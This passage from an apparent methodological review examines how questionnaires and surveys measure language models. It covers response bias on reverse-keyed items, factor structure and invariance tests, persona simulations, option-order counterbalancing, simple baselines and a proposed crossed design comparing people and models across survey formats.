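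The same equations give estimates of each respondent's trait and bias. The trait is 3 plus half the difference between the two averages (forward-keyed minus reverse-keyed), and the bias is half their sum, minus 3. Suppose a person and a model both average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of an extraversion scale, but the person averages 1.8 on the reverse-keyed items and the model averages 3.4.

| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items only | Score from reverse items only |
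|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Model | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The last column shows the reverse-keyed answers after flipping, so 3.4 becomes 6 − 3.4, or 2.6. A researcher who used only forward-keyed items would find the person and the model equally extraverted, but one who used only reverse-keyed items would find the model rather introverted.

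### How much of the bias ends up in the score?

The share of 81 to 90 percent describes differences in how models answer the two kinds of item. It does not mean that bias makes up that much of every finished personality score, because a questionnaire with both kinds of item cancels some of it. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the equation implies that the usual score is

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

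The model in the example scores 4.2 when no items are reverse-keyed and 3.4, its trait level, when half are. The inventory's neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so p, the share of reverse-keyed items, is 0.45 and only a tenth of the bias remains. A model with the same trait level and bias would score 3.48 on this scale.

Leaving noise aside, bias would cause 84 percent of the differences between models' neuroticism scores if every item were forward-keyed, but about 5 percent on the actual scale, which includes reverse-keyed items. The inventory that produced the headline correlations is therefore fairly well protected against the bias they reveal. The bias distorts scores most on questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items.

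Meyer and colleagues show that damage by adding 24 measures of risk preference, both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a task, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a problem in which the risky option's label or position is switched. For each of the 29 measures, they calculated how strongly the items correlate after flipping the scores on the reverse-keyed ones.

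On measures with almost no reversed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of whether items go together, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would call good or excellent. On balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha sank as low as −0.52. Alpha can turn negative because bias raises scores on forward-keyed items and lowers them on reverse-keyed items once those answers are flipped. Across the 29 measures, the proportion of reversed items almost completely predicted how consistent the models looked (r = −0.95). The relationship was much weaker in people (r = −0.41), whose answers stayed consistent on balanced measures.

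A high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire is therefore no evidence of a trait in a model. The low alphas on balanced questionnaires also weaken the case for personality profiles more than the share of bias alone does. Balancing removes the bias from the average score, but the remaining differences between models are not very consistent across items.

### What the 56 models can and can't tell us

The correlation test uses only differences between models. If every developer trained its models to be equally agreeable, that trait would add nothing to the variation, and the bias share could approach 100 percent even though every model was agreeable. In this sample, the models' estimated traits were mostly close to the midpoint, so there is little sign of a strong shared profile. Similarly, Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave middling answers when it received one item at a time and flattering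 answers only when it received items in batches. The models may therefore show little shared profile only when items are presented one at a time.

The sample also consists mainly of models that few people use as assistants. Forty-six of the 56 are open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Among these, bias fell only slightly with size, and the correlation between size and bias was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Among the ten, the correlations between forward and reverse averages were still positive but weaker, and ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

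How biased the proprietary models look compared with people depends on the human benchmark. Their typical bias equals that of the median person for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and is about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare models with the average of all the people, because averaging removes random noise from the human answers. On that comparison, the proprietary models are clearly more biased. But averaging 20,993 people also cancels out real differences between people who tend to agree and people who tend to disagree. Few individuals would look unbiased next to that average, so the median person seems the fairer comparison for a single model.

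Models might also appear biased toward one end of the scale because they misread reverse-keyed items. A model that overlooked the reversal in "I keep my cool" and answered as if the statement were about worrying would have similar averages on both kinds of item. Across models that differed in neuroticism, the two averages would then correlate positively, and differences in the trait would look like bias in the test. The team checked for one form of this misreading by leaving out every reverse-keyed item that contains a negation, and the correlations hardly changed. The lottery tasks have no opposite statements to misread, yet consistency depended on balance there too. A preference for certain answers is therefore the more likely explanation overall, though not necessarily for every model.

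Some models are biased toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, which is hard to explain by training that rewards agreement with users. A model's bias is fairly stable within one type of instrument, but less so between questionnaires and tasks. A correction estimated on a personality inventory may therefore not work on a risk task.

### Do personas restore the human pattern?

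A researcher who simulates respondents could object that models shouldn't be expected to show human-like traits in their default state, and that the right population to study is many personas played by one model. Sühr and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

They first gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without personas and measured "agree bias", the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items. This equals twice the b in Meyer and colleagues' equation. Agree bias was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, compared with an average near zero among about a million people who had taken the test online. GPT-4's value was higher than those of 89 percent of these people, so it was unusual but within the human range.

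The second experiment used the BFI-2, a newer Big Five questionnaire with 60 items, and 100 short personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga. In human samples, the items form five clear groups, one per trait, and each trait's reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction from its other items. None of the models reproduced the five groups, though GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent.

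The team then measured how well the intended factor model fits the answers. One common index of fit, the CFI, should be at least 0.95. The table gives the CFI and Cronbach's alpha for the version of the test in which the prompt included the language model's earlier answers.

| | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait tested alone | CFI, three sub-factors per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
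| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha but the worst overall fit, so answers to items can correlate without the items measuring the intended traits. The human results complicate the argument, because in the simplest statistical model none of them reaches 0.95 either, and GPT-4 fits as well as people do. The human figure for all five traits comes from the other questionnaire. People and GPT-4 differ when the statistical model is made more realistic. Adding sub-factors brings the fit for people close to acceptable, and adding a factor for the tendency to agree makes it acceptable or very nearly so. GPT-4's fit gets worse with sub-factors, and the version with the agreement factor produced no solution for any of the language models.

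Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models. The models' answers didn't fit the questionnaire's intended structure, so the comparison failed at the configural step and the researchers never compared loadings or intercepts across groups.

The personas might be part of the problem. Knowing someone's job and that they like yoga doesn't help much in predicting whether they worry or keep promises. If the descriptions hardly vary in neuroticism, the answers can't show a clean neuroticism factor, however well the model plays each persona.

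### The October 2026 audit of decision models

Using profiles of real respondents instead of invented personas does not remove this difficulty. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) reused the survey of 263 Lithuanian employees from their earlier audit. This time they tested 14 *decision models*, language models that return a probability for every point of a rating scale instead of writing text, alongside 47 ordinary generative models. As in the earlier audit, each model answered from the profiles of real employees, here 100 of them.

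Decision models can't refuse or give an invalid answer, so using them avoids several problems that earlier comparisons had with reading a model's output. Their answers still didn't reproduce the human factor structure. The audit uses Tucker's φ to compare each model's factor loadings with those of the human reference sample. A φ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.85 is the usual minimum for a fair one. The 14 decision models scored between 0.39 and 0.79. The median generative model scored 0.82, and the highest-scoring one, MiniMax M3, scored 0.87. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.97, though the employees have an advantage because they are also part of the reference sample.

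The items correlate more strongly in the generative models, at 0.36 on average, than among the employees, at 0.22. The decision models are closer to the human level, but the profile mostly moves all of a simulated employee's answers up or down together, so the subscales are less distinct.

Reverse-keyed items were a problem again. On a five-point item about usually resisting new ideas, the employees averaged 1.86 and Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86, as if the statement praised new ideas. For this model and several others, nearly all the excess agreement came from reverse-keyed items. That looks more like misreading the reversal than a general preference for high numbers, the alternative that Meyer and colleagues had mostly ruled out for their own sample. The averages can't show which explanation is right for each model, but misreading clearly deserves more weight here.

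The audit also suggests why personas can restore the factor structure only to a limited extent. With the same profile details, a statistical model fitted to 163 other employees forecast individual answers only 1 percent better than those employees' answer frequencies did. All 14 decision models forecast worse than the frequencies, by 6 to 55 percent. The profile leaves out most of what makes one employee's answers related to one another, such as temperament or a bad year at work. A model can reproduce the correlations only by inventing such differences between people, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think generative models do this too much.

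This also affects comparisons that need only metric invariance. In the answers generated by GPT-5.4-mini, attitudes to change correlated with work performance at 0.75, compared with 0.37 among the employees. The decision model Jev 1.13 distorted the relationships less. A regression fitted to its answers predicted real employees' performance about as well as one fitted to other employees' answers, though the test used a single split of the data.

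### One pattern behind 45 questionnaires

If questionnaires measured different traits in models, a model's empathy score should be a poor predictor of its score on, for example, need for closure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to well-being, one item at a time. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and looked for patterns across the scores. The largest component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation, and the next largest for 12 percent. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the largest component at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

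Some overlap between scales is normal, since people who score as anxious on one usually do on another. The study has no human answers to the same set, so the 47.1 percent can't be compared with a human figure. The team built each score from the strongest pattern in that questionnaire's answers rather than using the usual trait scores. This method favours any tendency that affects many items, including response bias.

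A general tendency to say yes can't fully explain the component, because some statements correlate positively with it and others negatively. Three psychology interns rated about 300 items on what they describe. Items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, tended to correlate positively, and socially desirable items negatively. Together with four other properties, these ratings explained 22 percent of the differences between items. When the models were prompted to answer as a typical human, their disagreement shrank most on a set of items that closely track the component.

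Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. A model that has learned to deny having feelings may score low on anxiety, empathy and loneliness scales at once. That combination would indicate an unusual personality in a person, but in a model it may only result from how the developer taught it to talk about itself. Most of the variation between items remains unexplained, so other tendencies could matter just as much.

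### Self-description and behaviour

The factor structure describes how answers relate to each other, but a trait should also show in what a respondent does. Earlier studies found little connection between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour. However, those studies used questionnaires written for people, so the weak connection could be due to items that don't apply to software, such as those about parties and nerves.

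Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, ruled out that explanation by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors that reappeared when he split the data, with alphas of at least 0.93.

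He then had the models respond to 20 everyday user requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated a sample of these 2,500 replies. A panel of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, rated the full set, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
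|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The human and model raters agreed much better with each other, so the replies contained visible differences between models.

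With 25 models, the estimates for single factors are rough, and the correlation for verbosity could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. The human ratings were also imperfect, so even an accurate self-description could reach a correlation of at most 0.55 to 0.78. Correcting for this left the correlations near zero for every factor except verbosity. Verbosity is a partial success at best, since models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably more words (r = 0.12).

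High alphas also call for caution here. About half of the items were originally reverse-keyed, but Contreras kept only the items that loaded strongly on one factor, then set each one's scoring direction by its loading in the models' answers. If a factor partly reflected response bias, this procedure would preserve that bias, so the instrument can be very consistent without the protection against it that balanced keying gives.

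People's self-descriptions also match their behaviour imperfectly, and they tend to agree best with observers' impressions for traits that are easy to see. The study did not have people describe themselves and respond to the same requests, so we can't tell from it how much smaller the gap between self-description and behaviour would be for them. Its results do show that writing items for models is not enough to close that gap.

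### Can human tests apply to models at all?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to models and develop new tests instead. They compare a model's personality score to the reading of a heart monitor strapped to a robot arm, where a zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. They say a test's items, scoring and interpretation are fitted to a particular human population, so anyone who uses the test on another population has to show again that it works.

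A human-looking score is weak evidence that a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in people. People's average Big Five scores lie between about 2.9 and 3.7 on the five-point scale. In a balanced questionnaire, half the items are reverse-scored, so a program that answers 5 to every item scores 5 on one half and 1 on the other. Its average is 3, close to a typical human score, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

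Other evidence suggests that questionnaires can measure personality in models. Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, tested 18 models, many of them with personas. According to Meyer and colleagues, this work reports reliable and valid measurements of personality, and the measured traits also showed in text the models wrote afterwards. An early version of the paper found considerably higher reliability for Google's PaLM models than Sühr and colleagues found in 2023 for the models they tested.

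Response bias can't easily explain that reliability, because the early version used the 300-item inventory, which has nearly balanced keying. If simulated respondents differed only in bias, alpha on such an inventory would be low or negative. The disagreement with Meyer and colleagues may arise because the studies varied different things. Meyer and colleagues compared different models under the same prompt, while Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the same model under different descriptions. A prompt about a sociable person could well push answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, even if the default answers of two models differ mostly in bias. The questionnaire would then be a reasonable check on whether a model follows a description, but that wouldn't make it a measure of the model's own character.

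In 2023, Sühr and colleagues offered two further explanations for the high reliability. The inventory's length may have raised it, since the inventory is five times as long as the BFI-2 and longer tests tend to be more reliable. Alternatively, PaLM may have been better at simulating people. In either case, high reliability wouldn't show that the model's answers have the same factor structure as people's.

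Defenders can also point out that strict invariance often fails between human populations, and argue that it would be unfair to require it of models. When psychologists compare countries or languages, they commonly find similar loadings but some different intercepts, perhaps because a translated statement sounds milder. They usually drop or adjust the items that differ, or compare relationships instead of averages, rather than conclude that people in one country lack personality traits.

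This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a comparison because one of the stricter tests failed, but it is less effective against the results above. Differing intercepts leave the basic structure in place, whereas the models in the 2023 study didn't produce the five traits, and the default answers of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models reversed the sign of the relationship between opposite statements. Adjusting a few intercepts can't fix either problem. Invariance would have to be shown for the particular models, prompts and questionnaire in use. Showing it for one model under persona prompts doesn't justify using scores from another model in its default state.

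It is also too early to conclude that models have no stable dispositions. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that models' scores vary more than people's when the test is repeated, and propose that a model's personality depends on its input. Contreras, by contrast, found that models' self-descriptions barely changed between runs with the same items, but that questions about a described situation ranked the models quite differently from direct statements about the same behaviour. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the models lack dispositions or the questionnaires cannot detect them.

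This dispute applies only partly to opinion questions. If a pollster wants to know how many people choose "a good democracy", the number who choose it is the result, and interpreting it doesn't require a factor model. But response bias can shift that choice too, and a poll with one question per topic has no reverse-keyed item to reveal it. The 300-item inventory revealed the bias because it had items keyed in both directions for every trait, which almost no opinion surveys have.

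## How can a comparison keep the instrument from producing the result?

Opinion polls rarely have reverse-keyed items, so researchers need other ways to keep the form of a question from determining the answer. They can give people and models the same form of the question, average the answers over several forms, test the result against simpler explanations, or compare something other than percentages, but each of these only partly solves the problem.

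### Giving people the model's prompt

The most direct remedy is to ask people the question exactly as the model received it. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends this whenever nobody has tried the exact items and prompt wordings on people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing the abilities of AI systems, proposes giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the system, and using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The education requirement makes sense for a test of skills, but in an opinion survey it would exclude part of the public that the survey is supposed to describe.

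Some studies come close to this standard. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 162 people each completed 55 short prompts containing a blank. They read each prompt, pressed a key to reveal two possible answers, and chose the one more likely to fill the blank. This task is much closer to predicting the next token than answering an ordinary survey question is.

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), people and models received the same instruction to rate sentences from 1 to 10, but their workloads differed. The models rated 9,600 pairs of sentences and questions, one pair at a time, and justified each rating, while each person rated only some of the 240 sentences.

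Researchers also can't assume they know how people would handle a model's prompt. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people the kind of irrelevant and misleading instructions that others had tried on models. People ignored the irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well, as models do, but they followed the misleading instructions faithfully, which models did not. Earlier work had assumed that people would do badly with both kinds. These weren't opinion questions, but a survey researcher could easily make a similar wrong assumption.

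This remedy requires a new human sample in place of the archived survey answers. If people answer a lettered prompt ending in "Answer:", their percentages are a fair standard for the model, but the same people might have answered Pew differently.

### Giving the model the questionnaire

Adapting the model's survey to match the one people answered is cheaper than the reverse because the archived answers remain usable. The researcher gives the model the original wording, the original options in their original order, any "don't know" option, and the same rules for skipping questions. To reproduce the skips, the researcher can ask one question at a time and let each answer determine the next, as a web form does. In the Korean media survey, this would have kept models from seeing follow-up questions that people had skipped.

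Most studies match only part of the procedure used with people. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) keeps the original items as far as possible, but its prompt includes a rule that any response other than one of the listed phrases is invalid. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each simulated respondent answered 100 questions from the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies in random order. The prompt included up to three of that respondent's earlier answers, drawn at random. This gives the model some memory, but a real respondent can remember every earlier question.

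*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) follows the official survey formats, except that the team removed the option labels, replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in one questionnaire, and changed answers such as "Not Like Me" to "Not Like Them" because this gave better results. The edits are small, but the reason for the last one is risky. If "better" means closer to the expected answers, the team chose the wording partly because it produced those answers.

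Even a faithful copy of a questionnaire may not affect a model as the original affects people. In their October audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent decision models all 68 Lithuanian items in the order of the original questionnaire. When they split the request to one model, Tev1 4B, into three parts, 98 percent of its rounded answers stayed the same. The other questions in the request therefore had little effect on this model's answers, and keeping their order did little to reproduce the experience of filling in the form.

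Where a full match is impossible, the researcher can still list the differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report any differences between the AI evaluation and the human baseline test, along with the number of participants, the resources they could use and the time they spent. A survey comparison could similarly report the channel, option order, skip rules and treatment of refusals.

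### Rotating the options

If a model tends to choose the letter "A" or the last option in the list, asking the question once will mix that tendency with the answer. Counterbalancing repeats the question with the options in different orders and averages the results. A question with k options has k! possible orders, which is 24 for four options and 720 for six. *Cyclic permutation* uses only k of them. The researcher moves the first option to the end, asks again, and repeats this until the list is back in its original order.

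For a question about the most important national issue, the four orders could be:

1. economy, health care, schools, crime
2. health care, schools, crime, economy
3. schools, crime, economy, health care
4. crime, economy, health care, schools

Every issue appears once in every place. Let the model's probability for option i in place j be

p(i) + b(j)

where p(i) is its preference for the option and b(j) is the effect of the place. The probabilities add up to one in every order, so the b(j) add up to zero. Averaging over the four orders therefore leaves exactly p(i). If the letters stay in alphabetical order, b(j) includes the effect of the letter as well, and the average removes both.

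In the full set of 24 orders, each issue comes directly after each of the others equally often. In the four orders above, health care comes directly after the economy three times, and no other issue ever does. If reading about the economy makes health care seem less pressing, most of that effect remains in the average of the four. The formula also assumes that a given place adds the same amount to whichever option is in it, which can't be true of a model that is already nearly certain of one answer.

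Rotation doesn't suit rating scales, because it produces orders that no survey would give to people, such as "agree, disagree, strongly disagree, strongly agree." Researchers usually reverse the scale instead, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires* and *Psychometric Item Validation* do. Across the two orders, each end of the scale comes first once and last once, but the middle option of a five-point scale stays third. A preference for the third position would then look like a moderate opinion.

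Repeating one order many times is no substitute. In GYROval, the value benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, most models answered 225 scenarios 30 times each, for 6,750 answers per model. When answers to the same scenario resemble one another, the effective number is smaller by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With n = 30 and the median correlation of 0.985, the factor is about 30, so the 6,750 answers are worth only about 230. Asking again in another order gives the researcher far more information than a thirtieth copy.

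Counterbalancing the order of options for the model also creates a mismatch with human data collected in a single order. Suppose people and the model would both split 50–50 between two options if order had no influence, but primacy raised the first option to 54 percent in the human survey. The counterbalanced model is at 50 percent, so the researcher reports a four-point difference in opinion that comes entirely from the order effect in the human data.

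Showing the model the options only in the survey's order doesn't solve this. If the model favours the last option by 10 points, the first option gets 40 percent, and the gap grows to 14 points. That gap does reflect how the model would fill in this form, but it is even further from the true difference of zero.

The clean solution is to use human data in which the order also varied at random, and to average the human and model results in the same way. When the available human data has only one order, the researcher should report the model's result in that order as well as its average. If one of these results is above the public's and the other is below it, the comparison can't establish which way the opinions differ.

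### Could something simpler do as well?

Researchers should check for saturation before averaging results across labellings, because a model that always picks "A" can look perfectly balanced in the average. Kang's audit shows why they should also keep the results for each labelling. For questionnaire scores, balanced keying similarly exposes a preference for high or low numbers.

A model can pass these checks and still add nothing, so researchers compare it with a second sample of people or with a baseline, which is a simple rule that produces answers without a language model.

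| Comparison | What it uses | What doing better would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answers | Only the number of options | The model reacts to the content |
| Other respondents' frequencies | How often people chose each answer | The model knows something about this person or situation |
| Similarity of wording | The questions and a few known answers | The model uses more than similar phrasing |
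| A second human sample | Real answers from other people | The score can't tell the model from people, or it rewards something else |

Compared with forecasts based on other employees' answer frequencies, the median decision model's forecasts of real employees' answers in the October audit were 20 percent worse, and forecasts that gave every option the same probability were 42 percent worse.

Ordinary generative models did worse. Each model answered up to 20 times for the same person, and those answers served as its forecast. The median model was 57 percent worse than the frequencies, and so apparently worse than uniform answers, though that comparison isn't strict because this test used at most 30 of the 100 employees. The models did worse mainly because their repeated answers were far too concentrated. A model that gives nearly the same answer 20 times scores very badly when the employee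 chose a different one.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a consumer experiment on instant noodles from South Korea in 2010. The data were never public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. People saw 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands, and said whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. The main baseline ignores the promotion and predicts the pooled human answers every time.

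For the number of packs, no model beat the baseline, whose average distance from the human distributions was 0.641, compared with 1.467 for the best model. Several models came close to the average number of packs but did not reproduce how much people's answers varied. For the choice of brand, the best model was much closer to people than the baseline was, with a distance of 0.014 against 0.074 on a different measure. The models' usefulness therefore depended on the question, and comparing only averages would have hidden this.

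The pooled baseline has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same human answers it is supposed to predict, so it could not replace the survey. It is still a useful standard for judging a claim that a model understands how people react to each promotion, since the baseline involves no understanding of promotions.

### Predicting answers from wording alone

People who agree that automated cars are useful will probably also agree that such cars would help them. A computer can predict the second answer from the first using only the similarity between the two statements. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) tested whether language models predict answers better than this method does.

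The study used 22 questions on automated cars, answered by 500 people, and 21 on light electric vehicles, answered by 426. For each person, the researchers revealed about 20, 50 or 80 percent of the answers and asked three models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small, to predict the rest. The baseline turns each question and possible answer into a sentence, then into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It picks the answer whose embedding is closest to that of an answer already known for that person. The researchers built two versions of the baseline, each with a different embedding program.

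On automated cars, all three models agreed with the real answers better than both baselines did, regardless of the number of known answers. On light electric vehicles, the result depended on that number.

| Share of answers known | Models that beat both baselines on light electric vehicles |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | None |
| 50 percent | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 80 percent | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

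With only about four known answers, the models were no better than a rule that compares sentences. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl point out that the data on automated cars are public and the other data are not, so memorised answers may have helped the models on the car survey. Automated cars are also more widely studied than the other survey's subject. Two surveys are too few to separate these explanations, and the questions in one survey may also have been easier to predict.

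The light-vehicle sample originally had 646 people, but the team removed the roughly one-third who had a missing or "don't know" answer. The models therefore had to predict answers only for people who gave an opinion on every question.

The wording baseline matters for correlations as well as for single answers. If two items say nearly the same thing, people's answers to them will correlate, and so will the answers of almost any system that treats similar sentences alike. Reproducing that correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how attitudes are related in a population.

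### When real people fail the test

A baseline can also show that the score is too crude. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combine several kinds of similarity to human data, including answer frequencies, correlations and group differences, into a score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored 0.81 when compared with all 263 employees. A statistical program that imitates the frequencies and correlations in other employees' answers scored 0.82, so the language model appears at first to add nothing.

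But the program had learned from 163 people who were part of the comparison group. When the team scored everything against only the other 100 employees, the program averaged 0.75 and the best language model reached 0.84. Samples of 100 real people, drawn from the remaining employees, averaged 0.79. Eight language models scored higher than these samples, but that doesn't show that they answer more like employees than real employees do. Some parts of the score vary a lot between any two groups of 100 people, and a model can do well on them by luck.

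The result also depended on how a decision model's probabilities were turned into one answer. The same output from the model Jev 1.13 scored 0.68 with the rounded average, which would have placed the model 27th among the 47 generative models, and 0.79 with the most probable answer, which would have placed it fifth. Researchers have to choose the method before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick whichever one gives the result they want.

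### Does a stable ranking help?

If percentages depend so much on the instrument, it might be safer to compare only how models rank. GYROval is the most thorough test of this idea. Each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its choices that express secular or emancipative values (roughly, values that favour personal autonomy and equality). Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models, varying the subject and the model's role, which could be to give advice, act as an agent, choose on someone's behalf or judge another person's behaviour.

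The scores varied a lot by role and subject. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57.3 percent of the time as agents and 79.7 percent as judges, a difference of 22.4 points. The largest difference between subjects was 20.7 points. Yet the models' rankings agreed across roles and subjects more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both value scales.

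The ranking of models was only partly stable. The average rank correlation between roles was 0.65 on the emancipative scale but only 0.35 on the secular one, and models in the middle of the ranking often changed places. T-lite went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale when its role changed. The order changed less between languages, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.79 for the 11 models that also answered in Russian. Two of the 20 models gave the same answers as each other throughout, so the ranking contains only 19 distinct entries.

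A response bias could help keep the models' ranking stable. The options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or emancipative one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the team could identify it automatically. A model that prefers the second option would score higher in almost every role and subject, so its rank would be steady partly for a reason unrelated to values. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but the team no longer has the pilot's details, so nobody can check how small an effect it could have detected.

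GYROval has no human answers, and the order of the models can't show where people would rank. If people chose the secular or emancipative option in 70 percent of scenarios in every role, the average model would be about 13 points below them as an agent and 10 points above them as a judge. The order of the models could still be the same in both roles. Models can be ranked against each other as long as a change of role affects them about equally. To add people to the ranking, the change must also affect people by the same amount, which an experiment with models alone can't test.

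### Comparing changes

Researchers can also compare how much people and models react to the same change in a question. If response bias adds 10 points to both versions of the question, subtracting one result from the other removes the bias. This fails when the bias differs between the versions, as it would if one version were positive and the other negative.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail at a time in the employees' profiles. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial position moved the median generative model's scale scores by 0.47 standard deviations of the human scores. Real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. These figures are nearly equal, but they measure different things. The switch changes only the job, while real managers may also be older or have worked longer, and those differences contribute to the human gap.

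The unit of measurement can also change which effect looks larger. When the researchers changed the level of education, generative models moved by 0.32 human standard deviations and decision models by 0.22. When they instead divided each shift by how much it varied between simulated employees, the figures were 0.68 and 1.06, which reversed the order. Decision models moved nearly every simulated employee by the same amount, so dividing by that small variation made a modest effect look large. Human standard deviations are the better unit for comparing models with people.

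### An experiment with people and models in every format

A crossed experiment measures the effect of the format, whereas the earlier remedies mostly hold the format constant or try to subtract its effect. Researchers would recruit people first, then randomly assign each to a telephone interview, a web form or the text prompt normally given to models. Models would receive three matching versions: a transcript of a telephone interview up to the point of the answer, the text of the web page, and the usual prompt. The question wording and the answer options, including any "don't know", would be the same in every version, and the order of the options would vary for both people and models.

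For each format, the gap is the model's percentage minus the people's. The format effect among people is the difference between two groups of people, and the same subtraction gives the format effect for the model. If the two format effects are equal, the gap is the same in every format. If they aren't, there is an *interaction*:

interaction = (model − people, in the prompt format) − (model − people, on the web)

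The table shows invented percentages for one answer.

| | Phone | Web | Prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Gap for Model A | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Model B | 58 | 60 | 74 | 64 |
| Gap for Model B | −2 | +10 | +22 | +10 |

Both models are 10 points above people on average. Model A's gap is the same in every format, because each format moves its answers exactly as it moves people's. Model B's gap almost disappears by phone and more than doubles in the prompt format, and the interaction between web and prompt is 12 points. Any single figure for the gap between people and Model B would therefore depend on which formats the researcher included.

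A typical existing comparison uses only two cells of this table. Model A appears to be 2 points above the public when people are interviewed by phone and the model is given a prompt, and 12 points above when people answer on the web. The true gap is 10 points, but a researcher with only two cells couldn't tell that either estimate was wrong.

The human groups would have to be large. With 1,500 people in each format and an evenly split question, chance alone makes the difference between two formats uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, and weighting adds to that. Pew's average gap between phone and web was only 5.5 points. More answers from the model wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the human results. The researchers would also need several versions of each model prompt, because the effect of a quirk in one template could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the format. They would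 need many questions too, because format effects vary by topic.

An AI voice interviewer could make the telephone group more uniform. Tirumala and colleagues describe such systems running a 123-question survey with branching questions, and randomising the order of questions and answers. But people may react differently to a machine than to a human interviewer, so adding it as a fourth format would be safer than replacing the human interviewers.

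The model's telephone version would still be a text describing a call, with no real interviewer. If people's answers changed between phone and web and the model's did not, an interviewer might have no effect on the model's answers, or the transcript might have imitated an interviewer poorly. Trying several transcripts, some with more detail about the interviewer, would help separate the two explanations.
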